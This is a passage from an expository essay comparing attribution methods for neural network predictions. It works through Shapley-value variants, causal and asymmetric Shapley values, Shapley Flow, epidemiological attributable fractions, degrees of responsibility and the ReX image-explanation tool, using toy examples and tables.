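The same distinction underlies a dispute about absent pixels. In the earlier collection, half the images are blank and half are full, so the average output is 5. Among the images that contain grass, the average is 9, because they all contain the cow too. If we instead paste grass into a random image, the output is 3 or 9 with equal probability, and the average is 6. Observing grass raises the expected output by 4, but pasting it in raises it by only 1, because the other 3 comes from the cow that appears with the grass.

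The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(A = 1) for the second case, an intervention on A. Setting one input leaves the others with their natural mix of values:

E[f | do(A = 1)] = average of f(1, B, C, D) over the natural mix of B, C and D

This is the value function with independent draws. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* therefore concludes that independent draws are the right choice for explaining a model, and that researchers made SHAP worse by replacing them with better estimates of conditional averages.

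In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers repeatedly picked four measurements from a dataset of smartphone movements and fitted a linear model to predict one from the other three. They took each input's true contribution to be its weight times its distance from the mean. Attributions based on independent draws came closer to this value than those based on conditional draws. For a linear model, however, the method using independent draws computes exactly this quantity, so the experiment shows how far apart the two approaches can be but adds little to the argument for either.

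Defenders of conditional draws object that independent draws create unrealistic inputs. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example from census data, where an independent draw can combine "never married" with "husband".

Conditional draws avoid such inputs, but they can give credit to variables the model never uses, as they did to patch D. In the X₁ + X₂ example from Il Idrissi and colleagues, the size of this credit depends on the correlation ρ between X₁ and the unused X₃. All three variables have a variance of 1, and X₂ is independent of the other two. X₃ explains ρ² of the variance of X₁, which is ρ²/2 of the output's variance. It gets this credit only when it enters before X₁, which happens in half of the orders, so its Shapley share is ρ²/4, and the share of X₁ falls by the same amount. As ρ approaches 1, the shares of X₁ and X₃ both approach a quarter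 of the variance, although deleting X₃ would never change a prediction.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression. The model used only three of ten measurements, but with conditional draws, the other seven also received credit. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that an auditor checking whether a model ignores a protected characteristic could wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

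An auditor can also be misled in the other direction. If a lender's model leaves out sex but uses occupation and marital status, independent draws give sex a share of zero, even if the other two variables largely act as proxies for it. Conditional draws would give sex a share because it is informative about the prediction, but a third factor could produce that correlation without sex causing the prediction. Independent draws are better suited to the narrower question of what the network does with its inputs, as long as its outputs for unusual combinations of inputs are meaningful.

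### A chain of two variables

Several methods still require the anchor value and attributions to add up to the output, but also use knowledge about the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) compares them on a chain in which the season affects the temperature and a model predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature alone.

Let x₁ be the warmth of the season and x₂ the temperature of the day, both measured from their yearly averages. A season of warmth x₁ raises the day's expected temperature by 0.5x₁. The model is f = 2x₂. On a day when x₁ is 4 and x₂ is 3, the prediction is 6 above average. Based on the season alone, the expected temperature is 2, so the day is one degree warmer than expected.

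With independent draws, the season gets 0 and the temperature gets all 6, because the model doesn't use the season. Suppose instead that the value function includes the effects an intervention would have in the world. Setting the season to 4 then raises the expected temperature to 2 and the expected prediction to 4. Setting the temperature to 3 raises the prediction to 6, whatever the season. The season therefore contributes 4 and the temperature 2 if the season enters first, while the temperature contributes all 6 if it enters first. Averaging over both orders gives 2 to the season and 4 to the temperature.

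The causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues are these averages. The asymmetric Shapley values of Frye and colleagues use only orders in which known causes enter before their effects, so they give 4 to the season and 2 to the temperature. Restricting the orders this way keeps the method within the Weber set, so the shares still add up. But Frye and colleagues fill in absent variables with conditional draws, which matters when the correlation has another origin. The table gives the shares of x₁ and x₂ for four worlds that produce identical data.

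| Origin of the correlation | Independent draws | Conditional draws | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ affects x₂ | 0, 6 | 2, 4 | 4, 2 | 2, 4 |
| x₂ affects x₁ | 0, 6 | 2, 4 | 0, 6 | 0, 6 |
| A hidden cause affects both | 0, 6 | 2, 4 | 2, 4 | 0, 6 |
| Each affects the other | 0, 6 | 2, 4 | 2, 4 | 2, 4 |

Every pair sums to 6. The first two methods give the same answer in all four worlds. Asymmetric values treat a hidden common cause like a mutual influence and credit x₁ in both cases, although changing x₁ would not change the prediction under a hidden common cause. Only causal Shapley values credit x₁ exactly when changing it would change the prediction.

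Heskes and colleagues also split each share into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the change in the expected prediction when a variable takes its actual value and the absent variables keep their previous distribution. The indirect effect is the change caused by the resulting shift in the absent variables' distribution. In the chain, the season's 2 is entirely indirect. If the model also used the season, with f = x₁ + 2x₂, the prediction would be 10. The season would get 6, of which 4 is direct and 2 indirect, and the temperature would still get 4.

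Conditional draws would credit the temperature with more than 4 here, because a warm day is evidence of a warm season. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025) object to this kind of credit in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, using the example of a salary model. Education helps predict a person's age but does not affect it.

### Which order, and which intervention

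Heskes and colleagues used real rental data from Washington, D.C., to compare a day in October with one in December. Both had a temperature of about 13 degrees, and the model predicted about 6,100 and 6,200 rentals. Attributions computed with independent draws were nearly the same for both days and credited the temperature. Causal Shapley values also gave credit to the season, which distinguished a day that was cool for October from one that was mild for December. Asymmetric values put most of the weight on the season. Heskes and colleagues find their own causal explanation the most natural of the three but leave it to future user studies to confirm that practitioners agree.

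Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 and required age, sex, native country and race to enter the calculation before marital status, education and the other variables. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, accounting for about 3 per cent of the network's accuracy. Sex predicts several of the later variables, so entering before them gives it credit that they would otherwise share. The 3 per cent also measures an effect of sex only if there are no hidden common causes, which asymmetric values can't detect.

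Frye and colleagues also allow effects to be ordered before causes, for users who prefer immediate causes to root causes. In the chain, this order gives the temperature all 6. Users therefore have to choose which kind of cause to emphasise, and the choice can change the attributions even when the assumed causal link has no strength. Heskes and colleagues consider a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent switches is on. When the output is 1, each switch gets ¼. If we assume that the first switch precedes the second but has no effect on it, the asymmetric values become 0 and ½, while the causal Shapley values stay at ¼ each.

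A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), where Heskes and colleagues presented their method, raised a more basic objection. Earlier methods hold out some features to see how the model behaves without them. The reviewer asked why it should also make sense to intervene on the features that remain. It doesn't obviously make sense if the aim is to understand the model. The season doesn't appear in the model's code, so its attribution of 2 describes the model and the weather together.

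### Credit for the arrows

In the chain, the season's total effect on the prediction is 4 and the temperature's is 6. These effects sum to 10, but the prediction is only 6 above average. The season works through the temperature, so its 4 is counted twice. Any method that gives each variable one number and requires the numbers to sum to 6 must understate at least one of the effects. Causal Shapley values understate both. The model here has no interactions, so this problem is separate from the one that prevents attributions from predicting the effects of pixel changes.

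*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) avoids the double counting by assigning credit to the arrows of the causal graph instead of the variables. An arrow carries its source's current value to its target. Without the arrow, the target keeps using the source's anchor value. Like an ordinary Shapley value, an arrow's credit is an average over orders, in this case the orders in which the arrows can deliver their updates.

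To apply this to the chain, we add a third source for the one degree that the season doesn't explain:

| Arrow | Credit |
|---|---|
| Season to temperature | 4 |
| Other weather to temperature | 2 |
| Temperature to model | 6 |

Completeness now holds for every cut that separates the sources from the output. A cut just after the sources crosses the first two arrows, and a cut just before the model crosses the third. The arrows crossing each cut sum to 6, whereas all three arrows sum to 12. The season's full effect of 4 and the temperature's full effect of 6 both appear. A list with one number per variable could not include both and still sum to 6.

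Wang and colleagues use the cuts to explain the dispute about absent features. Drawing absent features independently corresponds to a cut next to the model, and asymmetric values correspond to a cut next to the root causes. Each method is faithful to what it treats as the model, but asymmetric values treat part of the world as belonging to the model.

*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2024) separates what a variable adds from what it inherits from its causes. In the chain, the temperature inherits two of its three degrees from the season and adds one itself.

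### From the prediction to the outcome

All the shares in the chain explain a prediction. Someone who wants to know why people actually rented more bicycles needs a different total. Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, propose do-Shapley values for such questions. The value of a set S of variables is the expected outcome after an intervention that sets them to their observed values:

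v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]

Here Y can be a real outcome, such as the number of rentals, and no predictive model is needed. If Y is a model's output, the shares still describe how the world affects the prediction.

For a real outcome, the shares add up to the expected outcome for the observed values minus the average outcome, but the actual outcome usually differs from the expected one. If the chain gives the true expected rentals, 6 above average, and the day's rentals were 7 above average, a remainder of 1 is left. Parafita and colleagues prove that this remainder can be assigned to a noise term without changing the other shares, if the noise simply adds to the outcome and no hidden cause links the outcome to the other variables. When they explained hourly rentals this way, noise was the second most important factor, after the hour of the day.

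Calculating do-Shapley values requires the full causal graph, and every v(S) must be identifiable, meaning the graph and observational data together determine its value. Suppose season and temperature had a hidden common cause as well as the arrow between them. Their observed relationship could then reflect the arrow, the hidden cause or a mix of both. Setting the season to 4 might raise the prediction by 4, by nothing or by some other amount, and more observational data wouldn't determine which. The total would still be 6, so checking the sum wouldn't reveal a wrong guess.

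Even when every value is identifiable, there are up to 2ⁿ of them, and in the original approach each may need its own formula and fitted models. Parafita and colleagues instead train one simulator of the whole causal graph and run every intervention on it. They also skip sets whose value must equal that of a smaller set. In the chain, for example, once the temperature is fixed, also setting the season changes nothing. On a simulated graph of 100 variables, skipping these sets reduced the time for 1,000 sampled orders from about 25 minutes to 21. In tests with known answers, simulators that fitted the data better also gave more accurate shares. But a good fit doesn't protect against errors in the graph, and Parafita and colleagues acknowledge that their method is sensitive to them.

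The other methods need less information. Asymmetric values require only a partial order, such as "age before education". Causal Shapley values also require the user to specify, for each group of variables with no internal order, whether their correlation comes from a hidden common cause or from mutual influence. The software package *shapr* (2025) requires the same information. Shapley Flow needs a graph of all the inputs.

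### Pixels as players

Even a partial causal order is hard to justify for pixels. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other because the same cow, sunlight and lens produced them, not because one pixel causes the next. The cow's body casts a shadow on the grass, but painting the cow pink in the image file doesn't change the shadow.

If all the pixels form one group whose correlations come from hidden common causes, then in the formula of Heskes and colleagues, setting some pixels leaves the rest with their natural mix of values. Causal Shapley values therefore equal those computed with independent draws, so the causal knowledge makes no difference. Asymmetric values have no order to impose here and use ordinary conditional draws, so for the collection of blank and full images the sky again gets as much credit as the grass.

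Causal knowledge could make a difference if the players were things in the scene. Parafita and colleagues mention several systems, some for medical images, that place an image in a causal graph with factors that describe it. In the example, the players might be the cow, the meadow and the light, which would affect the network's output through the image. The shares could still add up to the logit minus its average, apart from a remainder for details of the image that these factors don't determine. However, the shares would no longer form a heatmap.

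Someone would have to label the factors in many photographs and draw the arrows between them. The data would also have to contain the relevant combinations of factors, because do-Shapley values require every combination to have some chance of occurring. If every cow in the collection stands on grass, the photographs can't show what a cow on a beach would look like. This is also the situation in which a network learns to rely on the grass. Even with a complete set of photographs and a correct graph, the shares would explain the network's logit for "cow". To explain why a cow is present, the ecologist would have to make the cow's presence the outcome and leave the network out of the graph.

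## Causal measures that do not add up

Many researchers who study causes don't require the contributions of separate causes to add up to the whole effect. Epidemiologists publish percentages for the causes of a disease that can total more than 100, and computer scientists have defined degrees of causal responsibility with no fixed sum.

### Attributable fractions

An attributable fraction is the share of a disease's cases that would disappear if one risk factor were removed and everything else stayed the same. *Causal attribution fractions, and the attribution of smoking and BMI* writes it with Pearl's notation for interventions:

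attributable fraction = [P(disease) − P(disease | do(exposure = baseline))] / P(disease)

The numerator is the equivalent of an occlusion score for a whole population. Dividing the four-patch network's occlusion scores of 8, 6, 6 and 0 by the total change of 8 gives fractions of 100, 75, 75 and 0 per cent, which sum to 250 per cent. (Dividing by the full output of 9, as the formula does with the full risk, would give 89, 67, 67 and 0.)

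The sum is high because the same 6 units count three times. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* describes a medical equivalent, in which smoking, inactivity and a poor diet together cause a cardiovascular event. The event counts towards all three risk factors, which the paper presents as useful for prevention. A health department that can afford only one campaign needs to know how many cases that campaign would prevent. Dividing each case among three causes would understate the benefit of every campaign.

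Because the fractions overlap, subtracting them from 100 per cent doesn't show how much remains unexplained. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes reports that the major risk factors for breast cancer have a fraction of about 25 per cent. Some people took this to mean that 75 per cent of the disease isn't attributable to known causes, but an undiscovered factor could contribute to every case, including those in the 25 per cent.

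Some fractions fail to add up only because of the formula used to calculate them. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example in which one exposure doubles the risk of cancer for 20 per cent of people, another triples it for a different 30 per cent, and nobody has both. The paper calculates fractions of 16.7 and 37.5 per cent, which sum to 54.2, but a joint fraction of only about 44.4. It concludes that fractions don't add up even for exposures that never occur together. The gap arises because the formula for each exposure's fraction leaves the cases due to the other exposure out of the total. If the normal risk is one unit per person, 100 people have 50 + 40 + 90 = 180 units of risk. Removing the first exposure saves 20 units (11.1 per cent) and removing the second saves 60 (33.3 per cent), which sum to 44.4 per cent.

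Attributable fractions can also understate how many cases an exposure caused. Suppose an exposure causes 10 of 100 cases but prevents 4 others. Without it there would be 94 cases, so the fraction is 6 per cent, although the exposure caused 10 per cent of the cases. *Effect Modification and Its Impact on Preventable and Attributable Fractions* defines separate measures for these two quantities. *Causal models in epidemiology* describes another problem, which the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins pointed out in 1988. A workplace allergen may bring forward a case of asthma that would have developed later anyway. The usual formulas can't account for this, so they generally underestimate how many cases the allergen helped to cause.

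A network can have the same problem. In the earlier network that outputs 6 if A or B is present, blanking either patch alone doesn't change the output. Both fractions are therefore zero, although blanking both patches would reduce the output to 0.

### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, address such cases with an election that a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. No single vote made a difference, but it seems wrong to conclude that nobody was responsible for the victory. They therefore count how many other things would have to change before a given factor became decisive. If the smallest such number is k, the factor's degree of responsibility is

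1/(k + 1)

A factor that isn't a cause has a responsibility of 0. In an 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch sides before one more switch changed the winner, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6 and the total is 11/6. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six winning votes is decisive, so each has a responsibility of 1 and the total is 6. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), the measure agrees qualitatively with how people assign responsibility.

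The measure applies to events that either happen or don't, so using it on a network requires defining an event, such as the four-patch output exceeding 5. The full image scores 9, and blanking any one of A, B or C lowers the score to 3 or less. Each of these patches therefore has a responsibility of 1, and D has 0. If the event is instead that the output exceeds 2, A has a responsibility of 1 and the other patches have 0. In the network where either A or B is enough for an output of 6, each has a responsibility of ½ for that output, because it becomes decisive once the other is blank.

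Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name than "responsibility". A candidate's only supporter in a 1–0 vote and each of the 100 supporters in a 100–99 vote all have a responsibility of 1, although the 100 supporters may reasonably feel that they share it. The size of a contribution doesn't necessarily matter. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) considers two voters who support the winner, one with 1,000 votes and one with a single vote. If voters may split their votes, the second voter still has a responsibility of ½, because a 500–500 split by the first would make the single vote decisive.

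Chockler and Halpern propose weighting each factor to account for its size. In their example, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumps 100, and the porch, which can bear 999 pounds, collapses. They put each person's unweighted responsibility at ½, but by their own definition it is 1, because the porch would have held if either load had been missing. The weighted formula also gives 1 for both people. It works as intended for a weaker porch that either load alone would have broken, giving 0.9 and 0.1 where the unweighted values are ½ each.

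### Responsibility in image classifiers

ReX is a software tool that ranks pixels by their responsibility for a classifier's decision. In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) describe its method, which needs only the network's decisions, not its gradients or layers. They start from a fully masked image and look for the pixels that must be restored to recover the original class. An explanation is a set of pixels that restores the class and contains no smaller set that does so. A pixel's "sufficient responsibility" is 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains it.

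This reverses the original measure, as three rules for a network with three patches show:

| The network gives the class if | Original responsibility of each patch | Sufficient responsibility of each patch |
|---|---|---|
| all three patches are present | 1 | 1/3 |
| at least two are present | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| at least one is present | 1/3 | 1 |

For the event that the four-patch output exceeds 5, the sufficient responsibilities are ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ and 0. They happen to sum to 1, but the last two rows of the table have totals of 1.5 and 3. (The paper's pseudocode counts masked parts instead of restored ones, which would give A, B and C a responsibility of 1 each.)

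Calculating exact values would require testing every subset of pixels, so ReX approximates them. It cuts the image into four random rectangles, masks every combination of them and records which masked images keep their class. It keeps dividing the rectangles with high responsibility into four until a piece has fewer than ten pixels or all four pieces have equal responsibility. By default, ReX repeats this with 20 different starting partitions and averages the results. Finally, it adds pixels to a masked image in order of responsibility until the original class returns.

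Chockler and colleagues applied this last step to the rankings of other methods too and compared how much of the image each needed. These are the average percentages for ImageNet photographs:

| Method | ResNet50 | Vision transformer | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3 | 16.9 | 2.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9 | 62.8 | 3.4 |
| LIME | 6.5 | 22.5 | 4.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 40.6 | 47.1 | 34.1 |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9 | 54.8 | 43.6 |

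ReX needed the fewest pixels for all three networks, but its explanations for the transformer averaged 14 to 22 per cent of the image on the four datasets, not the 3 to 5 per cent the paper claims. LIME did better than ReX on the transformer in a test that adds pixels in order and tracks the network's confidence. The two complete methods in the table, Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP, did badly, but they are designed to divide up the whole output, not to find a small sufficient set of pixels as ReX is.

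ReX did worse in deletion tests, which Chockler and colleagues reject as a measure of quality. In their photograph of a starfish, four separate regions are each enough for the network to recognise it. The network can therefore still recognise the starfish after the most important region is deleted, even if the ranking is accurate.

ReX depends on masking, like most methods that remove pixels. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) acknowledges that almost every image ReX creates is unlike the training data. *3D ReX* (2025), which extends the method to three-dimensional brain scans, notes that researchers disagree about what makes a mask meaningful. The right mask may depend on the dataset, the task and the network. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses the pixel sets from ReX to produce altered medical images.

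### Necessary and sufficient pixels

An explanation can also list sets of pixels without assigning them numbers. In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern (2024) use a definition of explanation with two main requirements. Sufficiency requires that fixing the features in an explanation guarantee the outcome in every situation under consideration. Necessity requires that at least one of those features belong to a cause, which is a smallest set of features whose change would reverse the outcome, possibly with other variables held at their actual values. An explanation must also contain nothing superfluous. Chockler and Halpern prove that necessity follows from the other requirements if the features don't affect one another, as is true of pixels in an image file, and a few other conditions hold.

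The smallest set of patches sufficient for the four-patch output to exceed 5 is A, B and C together, and blanking any one of them reverses the outcome. When either A or B is sufficient by itself, one has to blank both to reverse the outcome. These sets show how the patches work together without dividing anything among them.

Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, use ReX to find sufficient sets of pixels in photographs. In a photograph that ResNet50 classified as a ladybug, a small set of pixels was sufficient for that class when everything else was masked. Restoring 10 or 20 more pixels (the paper gives both numbers) changed the class to a newt, even though the network classified the full photograph as a ladybug. So a set that is sufficient when the other pixels are masked can stop being sufficient when more of the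 image is visible.

Their explanations are "complete" in the sense of being both sufficient and necessary, not in the sense of adding up to the output. For a photograph of a washbasin, the sufficient pixels gave the right class with a confidence of only 0.04. A complete explanation reached 0.76, more than the 0.60 for the whole photograph, and masking it changed the class to "toilet seat". Reproducing the original confidence required 82 per cent of the image, including pixels that lowered the confidence.

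### Average causal effects

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, keep one number per input but explicitly drop completeness. They start from the average output under an intervention on one input and subtract the mean of such averages over all values the input could have:

effect of xᵢ = α: E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] − average of E[y | do(xᵢ)] over all values of xᵢ

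They argue that these numbers measure the causal strength of each input and aren't a linear approximation of the network, so the numbers don't need to sum to the output minus the anchor value.

The causal effect of an input that is either present or absent is usually defined as the average output with the input present minus the average with it absent. If each of the other patches is independently present half the time, the effects in the four-patch network are 3.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 0. These are the Banzhaf values, which sum to 6.5. In the earlier collection, where half the images are blank and half are full, the effects are 5, 3, 3 and 0, which sum to 11. The effects are larger there because B and C always occur together, so pasting in A more often completes the set of three.

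Averaging over the data for every input is slow, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues approximate the average. They take the output for the average input and add half the sum of the network's second derivatives, each multiplied by the covariance of the corresponding inputs. With A present in the same collection, the average input has B and C at half strength and gives an output of 4.5. The correction for B and C is 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, for a total of 6, which equals the true average. The approximation would usually have some error for a deep network.

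Chattopadhyay and colleagues' main argument against Integrated Gradients uses the function *y* = *ab* with an anchor of 2 for both inputs. When *a* = 3, Integrated Gradients attributes 3.5 to *a* if *b* = 5 and 51 if *b* = 100. They call this misleading because *a* has the same value in both cases. But raising *a* from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the output when *b* = 5 and 100 when *b* = 100, so it is reasonable for the attributions to differ. Averaging over *b* gives *a* the same effect in both cases because the average describes the population instead of the individual input.

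In an experiment with a network that reads sequences, only the first three inputs determined the correct class. The average causal effects of these inputs were 0.48, 0.72 and 0, while Integrated Gradients gave 0.51, 0.28 and 0.2. Replacing the first input with random values changed 1,956 predictions in a million, replacing the second changed 9, and replacing the third changed none. These results support the causal measure's zero for the third input but not its high score for the second. Integrated Gradients gives zero to any input that the network's output never depends on, so the output must have responded to the third input somewhere along the method's integration path, even if the predicted class stayed the same.

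### Shares of a cause

The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees (2009) defend the opposite approach in *Degrees of Causation*. They start from a test that legal theorists use, under which a factor is a cause if it is a necessary member of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. A factor's degree of causation is its share of all the cases in which any factor passes the test, so the degrees sum to 1. For the event that the four-patch output exceeds 5, the sets {A, B, C} and {A, B, C, D} both suffice. A, B and C are necessary in both, so each gets ⅓.

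Shares handle some cases better than responsibility does. The only supporter in a 1–0 vote gets a share of 1, while each of the 100 winning voters in a 100–99 vote gets 1/100. The smaller share fits the complaint that others voted for the candidate too, but it doesn't show that switching a single vote would have changed the result.

Shares are also useful when people have to pay for damage. Chockler and Halpern discuss two children whose rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, when one rock would have been enough to break it. Each child has a responsibility of ½, but under a standard principle of American tort law, if one of them is broke, the owner can recover the full $100 from the other rather than just $50. The law thus holds each child responsible for the whole loss, even though the owner is owed only $100 in total. So degrees of causation don't have to add up just because payments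 do.

The biologist Richard Lewontin made a more basic objection to shares in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974). If two people build a wall by laying bricks, we can count each person's bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we cannot sensibly say how much of the wall each built. In the four-patch network, the 2 that A adds by itself is like the bricks we can count, while the 6 is like the wall that needs both workers.

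Lewontin's criticism of the analysis of variance, that its results depend on which combinations of causes occur in the population, also applies to average causal effects. For example, A's average effect was 3.5 with one set of images and 5 with another. Dropping the requirement that attributions add up doesn't remove this dependence.

In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes how much each cause contributed from how much difference each made. When two forces act on a particle, each produces its own acceleration and the accelerations add, so we can find both. When genes and fertiliser interact in a plant's growth, we can find out how much shorter the plant would have been without the fertiliser, but not how many centimetres the fertiliser contributed.

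I find this objection convincing for interactions, but it only rules out dividing an effect among the causes that produce it together. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* describes an epidemiological measure that avoids this division and still adds up. It assigns weights to "causal pies", sets of causes that together suffice for a disease, and the weights sum to 100 per cent. In the four-patch network, A alone would get 25 per cent of the difference of 8, and A, B and C as a group would get the other 75 per cent, which need not be divided among them.

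The measures answer different questions about the same four patches:

| Measure | Question it answers | A, B, C, D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributable fraction | How much of the difference would disappear without this patch? | 100%, 75%, 75%, 0% | 250% |
| Responsibility for an output above 5 | How close is this patch to being decisive? | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 3 |
| Sufficient responsibility for an output above 5 | How few patches, including this one, are enough? | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0 | 1 |
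| Average causal effect, with each other patch present half the time | How much does adding this patch change the output on average? | 3.5, 1.5, 1.5, 0 | 6.5 |
| Braham and van Hees's degree of causation for an output above 5 | How large is this patch's share among the causes? | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0 | 1 |
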